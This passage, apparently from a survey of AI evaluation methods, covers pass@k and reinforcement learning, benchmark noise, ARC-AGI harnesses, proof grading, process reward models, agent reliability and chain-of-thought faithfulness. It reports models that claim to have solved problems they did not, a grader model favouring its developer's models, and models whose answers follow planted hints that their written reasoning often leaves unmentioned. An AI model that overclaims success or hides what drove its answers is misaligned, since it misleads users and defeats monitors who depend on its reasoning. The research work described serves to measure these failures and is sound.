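Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by allowing hundreds of attempts. They compared base models, which had not yet had this training, with their trained versions. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On six mathematics benchmarks, both versions used the same sampling settings and up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on problems with images, but the starting models for those had already had some other fine-tuning.

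The trained models were better at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at $k = 128$. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A made-up case with two questions shows how this can happen. The base model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 drops from almost 100% to 50%.

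With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with an accuracy below 5%. The base model correctly answered 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at least one of its solutions had valid reasoning for 24 of them. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, this was true for 5 of 6. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they tested this on only two problems. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve.

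Two replies from 2025 dispute the conclusion. Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if a language model judged its reasoning correct as well as its answer. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME at large $k$. In *ProRL*, researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that its base model failed on every attempt, but it showed no gain at large $k$ on some mathematics benchmarks.

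Hochlehnert and colleagues looked for the same loss of variety and found no consistent sign of it, but they tested only up to $k = 10$, and the curves in the original study mostly cross at larger $k$. One of their results fits the original claim. On AIME 2024, the trained model DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9.0 points at $k = 1$ but by only 0.2 at $k = 10$.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a pass@1024 of 64%, but nobody could use it for that problem without a reliable checker. Making existing skills more reliable can also let a model complete new tasks, because its chance of finishing a long task is the product of its chances of success at each step.

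So brief training on one kind of problem seems mostly to make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while longer, more varied training can probably add some new ones. Yue and colleagues suggested that more training, or training on multi-step interaction, might change their result. Both have since become common, and the models are far stronger. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved a longstanding open problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. But that doesn't settle whether training adds new solutions unless someone gives its base model a comparable number of attempts.

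### Sampling error on a 30-question exam

Researchers often test mathematical reasoning on AIME, an American competition with 30 questions a year. Suppose a model answers 21 of them correctly, or 70%. If the questions are a random sample from all the questions of that kind, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{30}} \approx 0.084$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 54% to 86%. A rival that scored 80% could easily be no better. To narrow the interval to 3 points either way, the exam would need about 900 questions.

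The formula is unreliable when scores are close to 100%. It gives a perfect score a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain, yet a model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 30 right about 4% of the time. The Wilson interval, which handles small samples better, runs from 52% to 83% for the model with 21 correct answers and from 89% to 100% for a perfect score.

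Repeating an exam averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the randomness in the choice of questions. Suppose that on a 30-question exam a model always solves 15 questions, never solves 3, and has an even chance on each of the other 12. Its average score is 70%, and single runs vary around that with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. Averaging ten runs cuts this to 1.8 points. For predicting the score on next year's exam, however, ten runs reduce the standard error only from 8.4 points to 6.3, because they all use the same 30 questions.

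When two models take the same exam, both scores depend on how hard the chosen questions happen to be, so testers should compare the models question by question. One method is the paired bootstrap, in which a program draws questions at random from the exam, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between the models' scores. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval for the difference.

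Many gains published in 2025 did not hold up when checked this way. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They reported that scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. The larger figures are probably ranges, though the paper calls them standard deviations, because a standard deviation on 30 independent questions can't exceed about 9 points, and none in the paper's main results does.

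Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, also changed accuracy by up to 15 points. Running the same test on a different computing cluster changed it by up to 8 points. Switching evaluation software usually made little difference, although one model scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with another.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under uniform conditions, running each model ten times on small exams such as AIME. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning. In the retest, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. DeepScaleR, also trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 37.0%. Its lead over the starting model is about three standard errors, while the best Open-RS lead is less than one. Several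 gains on the 2024 exam also shrank on the 2025 exam, which suggests that developers had tuned their methods to the older questions. All these models were small, most with at most 7 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size for the leading systems of 2026.

The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), from Microsoft, also found high variance on AIME 2025 in every model it examined, and warned that even two sets of five runs could lead to different conclusions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that training adds noise too. Repeating the same fine-tuning with different seeds changed accuracy more than any change it tested to the data or method. It estimated that confirming a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 training runs per method, and that a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number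 of runs needed.

A benchmark that generates its own questions can give much steadier scores than AIME. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, gave eight models 20 separately generated sets of questions. About 95% of the variance in scores came from stable differences between the models rather than from which set of questions they got. That share depends partly on how far apart the models are, because the same amount of noise is a smaller share of the variance when scores are more spread out. The test also used only easy questions.

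### ARC-AGI and the cost of a task

A higher score may be very expensive to achieve, so some testers plot accuracy against cost per task, the average amount a system spends on each one. A system is on the "Pareto frontier" of such a plot if no other system is both cheaper and more accurate. Results on the three versions of ARC-AGI show how fast that frontier has moved.

The first two versions of ARC-AGI are puzzles made of coloured grids. Each task shows a few grids before and after an unstated transformation, which the system has to apply to a new grid. The second version, launched in March 2025, has harder rules. The third followed in March 2026, according to ARC Prize, and replaced the puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a route to it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members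 of the public, and people solved all the games. The score also depends on how many actions a player takes compared with the median person who finished the level.

In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 did unusually well on the first version of ARC-AGI, but it cost $27 per task even in its cheaper mode. A person would do a task for about $5, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Scores were lower on the second version. In mid-2025, the best model ARC Prize had tested on it, Claude Opus 4, scored 8.6% at $1.93 per task. OpenAI's o3-pro cost four times as much and scored 4.9%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that later that year, the winner of a contest with strict limits on computing reached 24% at $0.20 per task.

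Both puzzle versions are now close to saturation. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several models at 98.5% on the first and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on the second. Cheap systems also score high. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Yi-Chia Chen won the contest with 91.25% on the second version's private tasks, and three other teams passed 85% (results of December 4, 2026). The winning systems can run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four modest graphics chips and 12 hours. It compresses an open model to fit the chips, then has several agents write and test programs that transform the grids. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component.

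AI models took less than eight months to reach a perfect score on ARC Prize's games. GPT-5.4 led an early leaderboard, copied on the site Elektrine, with 0.3% at a cost of $5,200. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, beating GPT-5.6 Sol's record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize says these results do not amount to artificial general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

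GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also depends on the harness. In the Standard harness, according to Faisal, the model scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. ARC Prize lists Fable at 97.7%, apparently with an adapter, so their ranking reverses when the harness changes. Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8% to 97.5%.

Astra's score depended on the model as well as the harness, contrary to the conclusion of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI had also tripled GPT-5.6's scores by preserving its reasoning and condensing its conversations. Tripling 7.8% gives only about 23%, so getting near 100% also required a stronger model.

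NVIDIA (2026) reported an even larger jump, from 30% for Claude Opus 5 alone to 100% inside NVIDIA's agent system. The 30% matches ARC Prize's result, so NVIDIA may be comparing runs under different test conditions. The harness may therefore not account for the whole 70-point gain.

ARC Prize now reports both a Standard harness score and an adapter score. It defends the Standard harness on the grounds that every company's model gets the same minimal interface, and that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it. But the same interface can still favour some models, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. Customers choosing a product will usually care more about the adapter score, because they can use the same features themselves.

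### The same model in different coding harnesses

In coding, the harness seems to affect token use much more than the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* ran two models in several harnesses on the same tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero in all but the largest comparison. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

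Such a large ratio is possible because a harness typically sends the model the whole record of the run at every turn. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the record. After 50 turns the record has 100,000 tokens, but the model has processed about 2.55 million in total. An agent that finishes in 25 turns processes only 0.65 million, about a quarter as many. The cost of a run therefore rises quickly if the harness lets the agent take unnecessary turns or never shortens the record.

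The harnesses also tended to fail in different ways. In Goose, most failures came from faulty reasoning. Agents in OpenHands often failed to verify their work or ran out of turns, while those in OpenCode often got stuck in idle loops or ran out of time. Both models showed the same patterns, which suggests that the harness caused them. A developer would notice the difference even if the pass rates were equal, because an idle agent would keep them waiting.

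Providers charge less for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed, so the bill is harder to predict from token counts. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million new input tokens but only $0.40 per million cached ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At those prices, the 2.55 million tokens in the example would cost about $20 with no caching, and under $2 if the harness kept everything but each turn's new text in the cache. The choice of model can matter as much. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' composite index for about 15% of the cost per task.

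Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, also compares coding agents as combinations of a model and a harness. Its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* covers 322 tasks from three benchmarks, with three attempts at each task. The cost figures include discounts for cached text but leave out infrastructure and the time people spend supervising. An earlier comparison used Claude Opus 4.7 throughout and changed only the harness, testing Claude Code, Cursor's command-line tool and OpenCode.

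The gap between 8 points in coding and 30 or more in ARC-AGI-3 probably exists because a coding agent can reopen the files to recover what it has forgotten, while in an unfamiliar game, much of what the model has worked out exists only in its notes and earlier reasoning. If the harness discards that reasoning, the model has to redo it.

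## Whether the reasoning behind an answer is sound

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, but the method is nonsense and will usually fail. Cancelling the threes in 13/34, for example, also gives 1/4, which is wrong. A grader that compares only final answers would still give full credit for 16/64.

A language model can give a correct final answer after invalid steps. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by the small model Qwen3-4B at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The puzzle had seven disks, which take at least 127 moves. At move 23 the model put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It then made more illegal moves, and at move 63 its output listed all the disks on the target peg. A grader that checked only the final position would have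 passed the attempt.

A correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when a model could easily have reached it another way. A model that reasons soundly on 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest will score about 55%, and about 27% of its correct answers will be guesses. Blind guessing rarely works on the AIME competition, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but a model can still work out a few small cases, spot a pattern and assume that it continues. If the pattern does continue, the model gets full credit without having shown why.

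### Grading whole proofs

A proof that reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning should earn very little credit. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four attempts per problem. Most of the models were tested within hours of the problems' release. The four graders had all been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two graders independently marked each solution out of seven points, giving partial credit for significant progress. The competition doesn't publish a marking scheme, so the researchers wrote one from solutions they had collected online and checked.

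The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0, while the other seven models scored 2.0 or less. Most of the points came from the two easiest problems. The most common errors were in logic, such as unjustified steps, and models often dismissed a crucial step as trivial. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

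Habits learned from training on final answers also caused some mistakes. Developers often tell models to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the conditions, then boxed only the number 2.

Petrov and colleagues also tried three models as graders, and gave each the marking scheme and a correct solution. These are some of the average totals out of 42:

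| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

o3-mini gave its own proofs higher marks than the strongest model's proofs. o4-mini's marks were closer to the human ones, but they were biased towards models from OpenAI, its developer.

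Models improved quickly after that. At the IMO in July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, a gold-medal result (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). The IMO's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI, which did not enter officially, had three former IMO medallists grade its proofs independently and then agree on the scores.

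Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2026. 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) reports that Huawei took part at the IMO's invitation and that IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed its score. 钟's *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (2026) describes Huawei's entry as an agent built for the contest, which could use software for algebra and for drawing geometric figures. Its marks are comparable with those of students, but students work without such tools. The other company was Xiaohongshu (RedNote), whose model dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of a family of three. Chen does not name a grader for that result.

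### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Between the two 2025 olympiads, researchers at Apple published a much more pessimistic result in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in small steps. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves with $n$ disks. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers have to swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move, so an answer that reached the right final position through an illegal move got no credit.

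Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 against its non-reasoning counterpart V3, on puzzles of varying difficulty. Each model had 25 attempts per difficulty level and up to 64,000 tokens. On easy puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well or better with fewer tokens. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero, and near that point the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens, though they had plenty left. Even putting a solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

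*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that appeared within days, credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its most damaging objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the models scored zero for failing to get them across.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model would write out. At about 10 tokens per move, a full solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 takes about 82,000, which exceeds the token limit. Most models failed before nine disks, where a full solution would still fit, but Lawsen pointed to an output that broke off with a remark about keeping the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, although the number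 of trials was small.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They noted that models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 trips. On the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255. This answers the point about length well, because a model that merely cut its answer short would not have made an illegal move. They also argued that standard programs for solving the puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning.

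In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that each side was partly right. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the need for a long answer, but the model still struggled from about eight disks. The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but the hardest cases were four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of trips work.

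Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi may also collapse even if a model is just as good at each move on larger puzzles. Suppose it gets each move right 99% of the time, regardless of the number of disks. Its chance of a perfect solution is $0.99^{2^n-1}$, which is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and under 1% for nine. Accuracy drops this quickly because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A constant error rate can't explain all of the Apple results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. Models also wrote less on harder puzzles, which a constant error rate would not cause.

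Later models still showed such collapses. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Beyond some level of difficulty, accuracy often fell by more than half. They interpret abrupt drops as a sign of pattern matching because they hypothesize that real reasoning would get worse gradually. The calculation above is a reason to doubt this interpretation, and their own paper includes a version of the same formula. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that two frontier models collapsed on long chains of logical steps when they had no tools, but being able to run code largely prevented the collapse.

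These studies predate the leading models of late 2026, so they don't show whether those models would fail, or at what length. The models of 2025 had trouble carrying out hundreds of exact steps without a mistake. The broader suggestion that models face a barrier to general reasoning looks much weaker now that some have earned perfect scores on olympiad proofs, which they can't do by following a known procedure. For most practical purposes, an agent can write a program to do the repetitive part.

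### Altered versions of familiar problems

Contamination can also let a model solve a problem without reasoning through it. To check for this, testers can change the names and numbers, reword the question, add an irrelevant fact, or alter a condition so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. For example, the River Crossing puzzle becomes much easier when the boat holds four instead of three, but a model that recites the well-known solution does no better on the easier version.

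If a model's score drops when problems are reworded or their numbers are changed, something specific to the original version was probably helping. It could be a memorised answer or familiar phrasing that made the problem easier to interpret. But the new version may also be harder, for instance because the arithmetic is messier, or the rewording may have made the question ambiguous. A person who sees a famous riddle with one word changed may also assume a misprint and answer the original.

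A model's lower score on altered problems may be noise. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 original problems and 84 of the altered versions, losing eight and gaining two. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Testers can reduce this noise by generating many variants of each question. They can also have people solve both versions to check whether the altered one is harder.

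Shojaee and colleagues compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Human contestants did better on the 2025 exam, but models did worse. This suggests that some of the 2024 questions had leaked into the training data, although the contestants in the two years were not the same people. A steady score on altered problems doesn't prove that a model is reasoning either, since those problems may also resemble its training data.

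Another variation removes a fact that the solution needs. If a model is asked how many pencils are in four boxes but isn't told how many each box holds, it should say that the question has no definite answer. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that most reasoning models raised this possibility very early in their reasoning, but then kept revisiting the question and seldom declined to answer. A test that recorded only the final reply would not have shown that the models had identified the problem. These were early reasoning models, and training that rewards only definite answers may have contributed to this behavior.

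### Grading single steps

To find out where a solution goes wrong, a grader has to look at its steps. Researchers call a model trained to do this a process reward model. They usually start with an existing language model and a large collection of solutions divided into steps. People mark each step as correct or incorrect, and the model learns to predict those marks. For a new solution, it estimates the probability $p_t$ that each step $t$ is correct. One way to get an overall score is to multiply them:

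$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Multiplying the step scores gives a six-step solution a score of 0.89 if each step scores 0.98. If one of those steps scores 0.2, the solution's score drops to 0.18, even if the final answer is right. Multiplying also penalises long solutions, so some researchers use the lowest step score instead.

Human marking is expensive. A cheaper method uses a program that stops a solution after a given step, has a model complete it many times, and labels the step with the share of completions that reach the correct final answer. Like final-answer grading, this method can reward a bad step that leads to a correct answer. For example, if a solution simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the sixes, nearly every completion will reach 1/4, so the invalid step will get a high score.

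Researchers test a step grader in two main ways. One is to have it choose the best of many solutions to each problem and count how often its choice has the right answer. This shows whether the grader is useful, but it could succeed by recognising features that merely tend to go with correct answers. The other, more direct test is to have it find the first wrong step and compare the result with experts' marks or, for puzzles, with exact marks from a simulator. Lightman and colleagues found in 2023 that feedback on steps worked better than feedback on outcomes in mathematics (cited in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*).

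Outside mathematics and puzzles, a step may be reasonable without being provably right. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) studied how agents plan chemistry experiments. In each simulated reaction, the agent had five rounds to work out which of 20 mechanisms was operating. Each round, it chose starting concentrations, and the simulator reported how well each mechanism fitted the results so far. Two LLM judges scored the agent's written reasoning from 0 to 2 on each of four things: updating its beliefs, telling the mechanisms apart, designing an experiment to separate them, and predicting what each would do.

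Two agents could identify the same candidate mechanisms and still get different scores. One proposed running a reaction with very little starting material, because one mechanism should then stall while two others kept going. The other proposed adding some of the product, a test that had little to do with the difference it had just identified, and made vague predictions. The judges gave both agents full marks for beliefs and for telling the candidates apart, but only the first got full marks for design and prediction.

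Two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 of the traces, six from each of ten models, on experiment design and prediction without seeing the judges' scores. Their average scores for each model were compared with the judges' using rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order. For prediction, the judges' correlations with the two experts were 0.86 and 0.92, close to the 0.94 between the experts. For experiment design, they were 0.82 and 0.58, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure ran from −0.12 to 0.88. Because these correlations compare averages, they support using the judges to rank models more than trusting their score for any single trace.

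Better-looking reasoning also didn't reliably lead to better results. When Kuroki and colleagues explicitly told nine models to follow the four steps, every model's average prediction score rose. Changes in how often the models identified the right mechanism ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The judges saw only the text of a plan, not how informative the experiment turned out to be.

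### Whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer

All these methods grade the reasoning as written, but a model can write a sound argument for an answer it reached for some other reason. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer. They usually can't observe that directly, so they add something themselves that could influence the answer.

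The usual experiment starts with a question that the model answers without help. The researchers then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and its reasoning should mention it. The result is

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that mention the hint's influence}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

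In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six types of hint to test whether models acknowledge the hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young. Runs in which the model ignores the hint don't count.

Young used the same six types, with somewhat more explicit wording, on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Across 498 multiple-choice questions, hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to size. The type of hint also made a large difference:

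| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The remaining type of hint moved the hinted answer to position A, so it added no text for the models to acknowledge. The models mentioned hints that suggested rule-breaking more often than hints that applied social pressure. This is mildly encouraging for someone monitoring an AI system, although ordinary flattery and consistency can also lead to bad decisions.

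The higher rates don't show that models became more honest after 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The definition alone can change the rate considerably. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same responses and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one classifier and seventh by another.

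How often a model appears to acknowledge a hint depends even more on whether researchers check its reasoning text or its final reply. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, only the reasoning mentioned the hint, and in 11.8% neither did. A user who sees only the reply would therefore miss most of these influences, and some companies hide the raw reasoning. The replies may omit the hint partly because they are short, since the model only has to select an option.

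On multiple-choice questions, a model that changes a correct answer for a reason unrelated to the hint will still pick the hinted option about a third of the time. The hint didn't influence those answers, so the model has nothing to report. *CRoS* (October 2026) makes such coincidences rare by using open-ended questions, and keeps only questions that the model gets right without the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (August 2026) found that results also vary with where and how the model receives a cue.

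Even if a model usually acknowledges the influence that researchers planted, the rest of its reasoning could still be inaccurate. Researchers can also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model may not have needed the text they removed or altered. Young summarises earlier experiments of this kind on Claude models, in which the effect varied considerably from task to task. Reasoning that is sometimes unfaithful can still help a monitor catch misbehaviour, but the absence of a suspicious remark isn't evidence that nothing improper influenced the answer.

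## Whether an agent succeeds every time

An agent that solves a task once may fail the same task on its next attempt. Suppose one agent always solves 70% of a benchmark's tasks and always fails the rest, while a second has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 70%. If each makes five attempts at every task, the first succeeds all five times on 70% of the tasks, but the second does so on only about 17% ($0.7^5$). If one success in five is enough, the second agent passes 99.8% of the tasks, while the first still passes 70%.

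An agent that fails the same tasks every time is easier to use without supervision, because its owner can learn which tasks those are and give them to people. An agent whose results vary from one attempt to the next may be more useful if a reliable grader can pick out a good attempt. A buyer can't tell from an average success rate which kind of agent they are getting.

### Passing every time on τ-bench

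In 2024, Shunyu Yao and colleagues published τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which an agent could pass some tasks by doing nothing. The agent works for an airline or an online shop, with a written policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing records. A language model plays the customer and follows instructions, such as to book a one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle on May 20th, preferably after 11 a.m., with three checked bags and no insurance. The grader checks the final state of the database. The conversation can differ from run to run, partly because the simulated customer words things differently, so a single pass is weak evidence that the agent will pass the same task again.

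Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. If $c$ of $n$ attempts succeeded, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no failure. With 7 successes in 10 attempts, 35 of the 120 groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 0.29. (Pass@3 for the same results is 0.99.)

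Cubing the success rate gives 0.34 instead. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this method overestimates reliability on average. If an agent's true success rate is 70%, its true pass^3 is 0.343, but cubing the rate observed in ten attempts gives 0.386 on average. Testers also have to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. The two agents that both score 70% have a pass^3 of 70% and 34%, which can't be calculated from their overall scores.

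### Four dimensions and twelve measures

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power expect a reliable system to do more than succeed repeatedly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on those fields to define four dimensions of reliability, which it divides into twelve measures.

| Dimension | Measure | What it looks at |
|---|---|---|
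| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task end the same way |
| | Action types | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take the actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool names change |
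| | Prompt | Accuracy when the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on tasks that succeed |
| | Brier score | How far confidence is from the result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are |

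All twelve run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. For outcome consistency, a task on which the agent succeeds in a share $s$ of its runs scores

$$(2s-1)^2$$

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task on which five runs all succeed scores 1, and so does one on which all five fail. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The robustness measures divide accuracy under altered conditions by normal accuracy and cap the result at 1, so an agent that drops from 60% to 48% when users reword their requests gets 0.8. The Brier score starts at 1 and subtracts the average of $(c-y)^2$ over all tasks, where $c$ is the agent's stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it turns out to be right and 0.81 if it turns out to be wrong.

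Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. For example, the *GPT-5.2* page on the Princeton group's public tracker lists the model's τ-bench scores as 0.80 for consistency, 0.92 for robustness and 0.69 for predictability, with an overall reliability of 0.81. The model's discrimination was only 0.57, where 0.5 would mean that its confidence was useless for telling successes from failures.

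Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging can hide rare disasters. But their safety score is itself an average. It is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that does the worst possible damage (severity 1) on 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that makes minor slips (severity 0.25) on 4% of tasks.

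### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran the tests with the harness of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that standardises how agents run and tracks their costs. One benchmark was GAIA, whose 165 questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each question has a short factual answer, and people typically get over 90% right.

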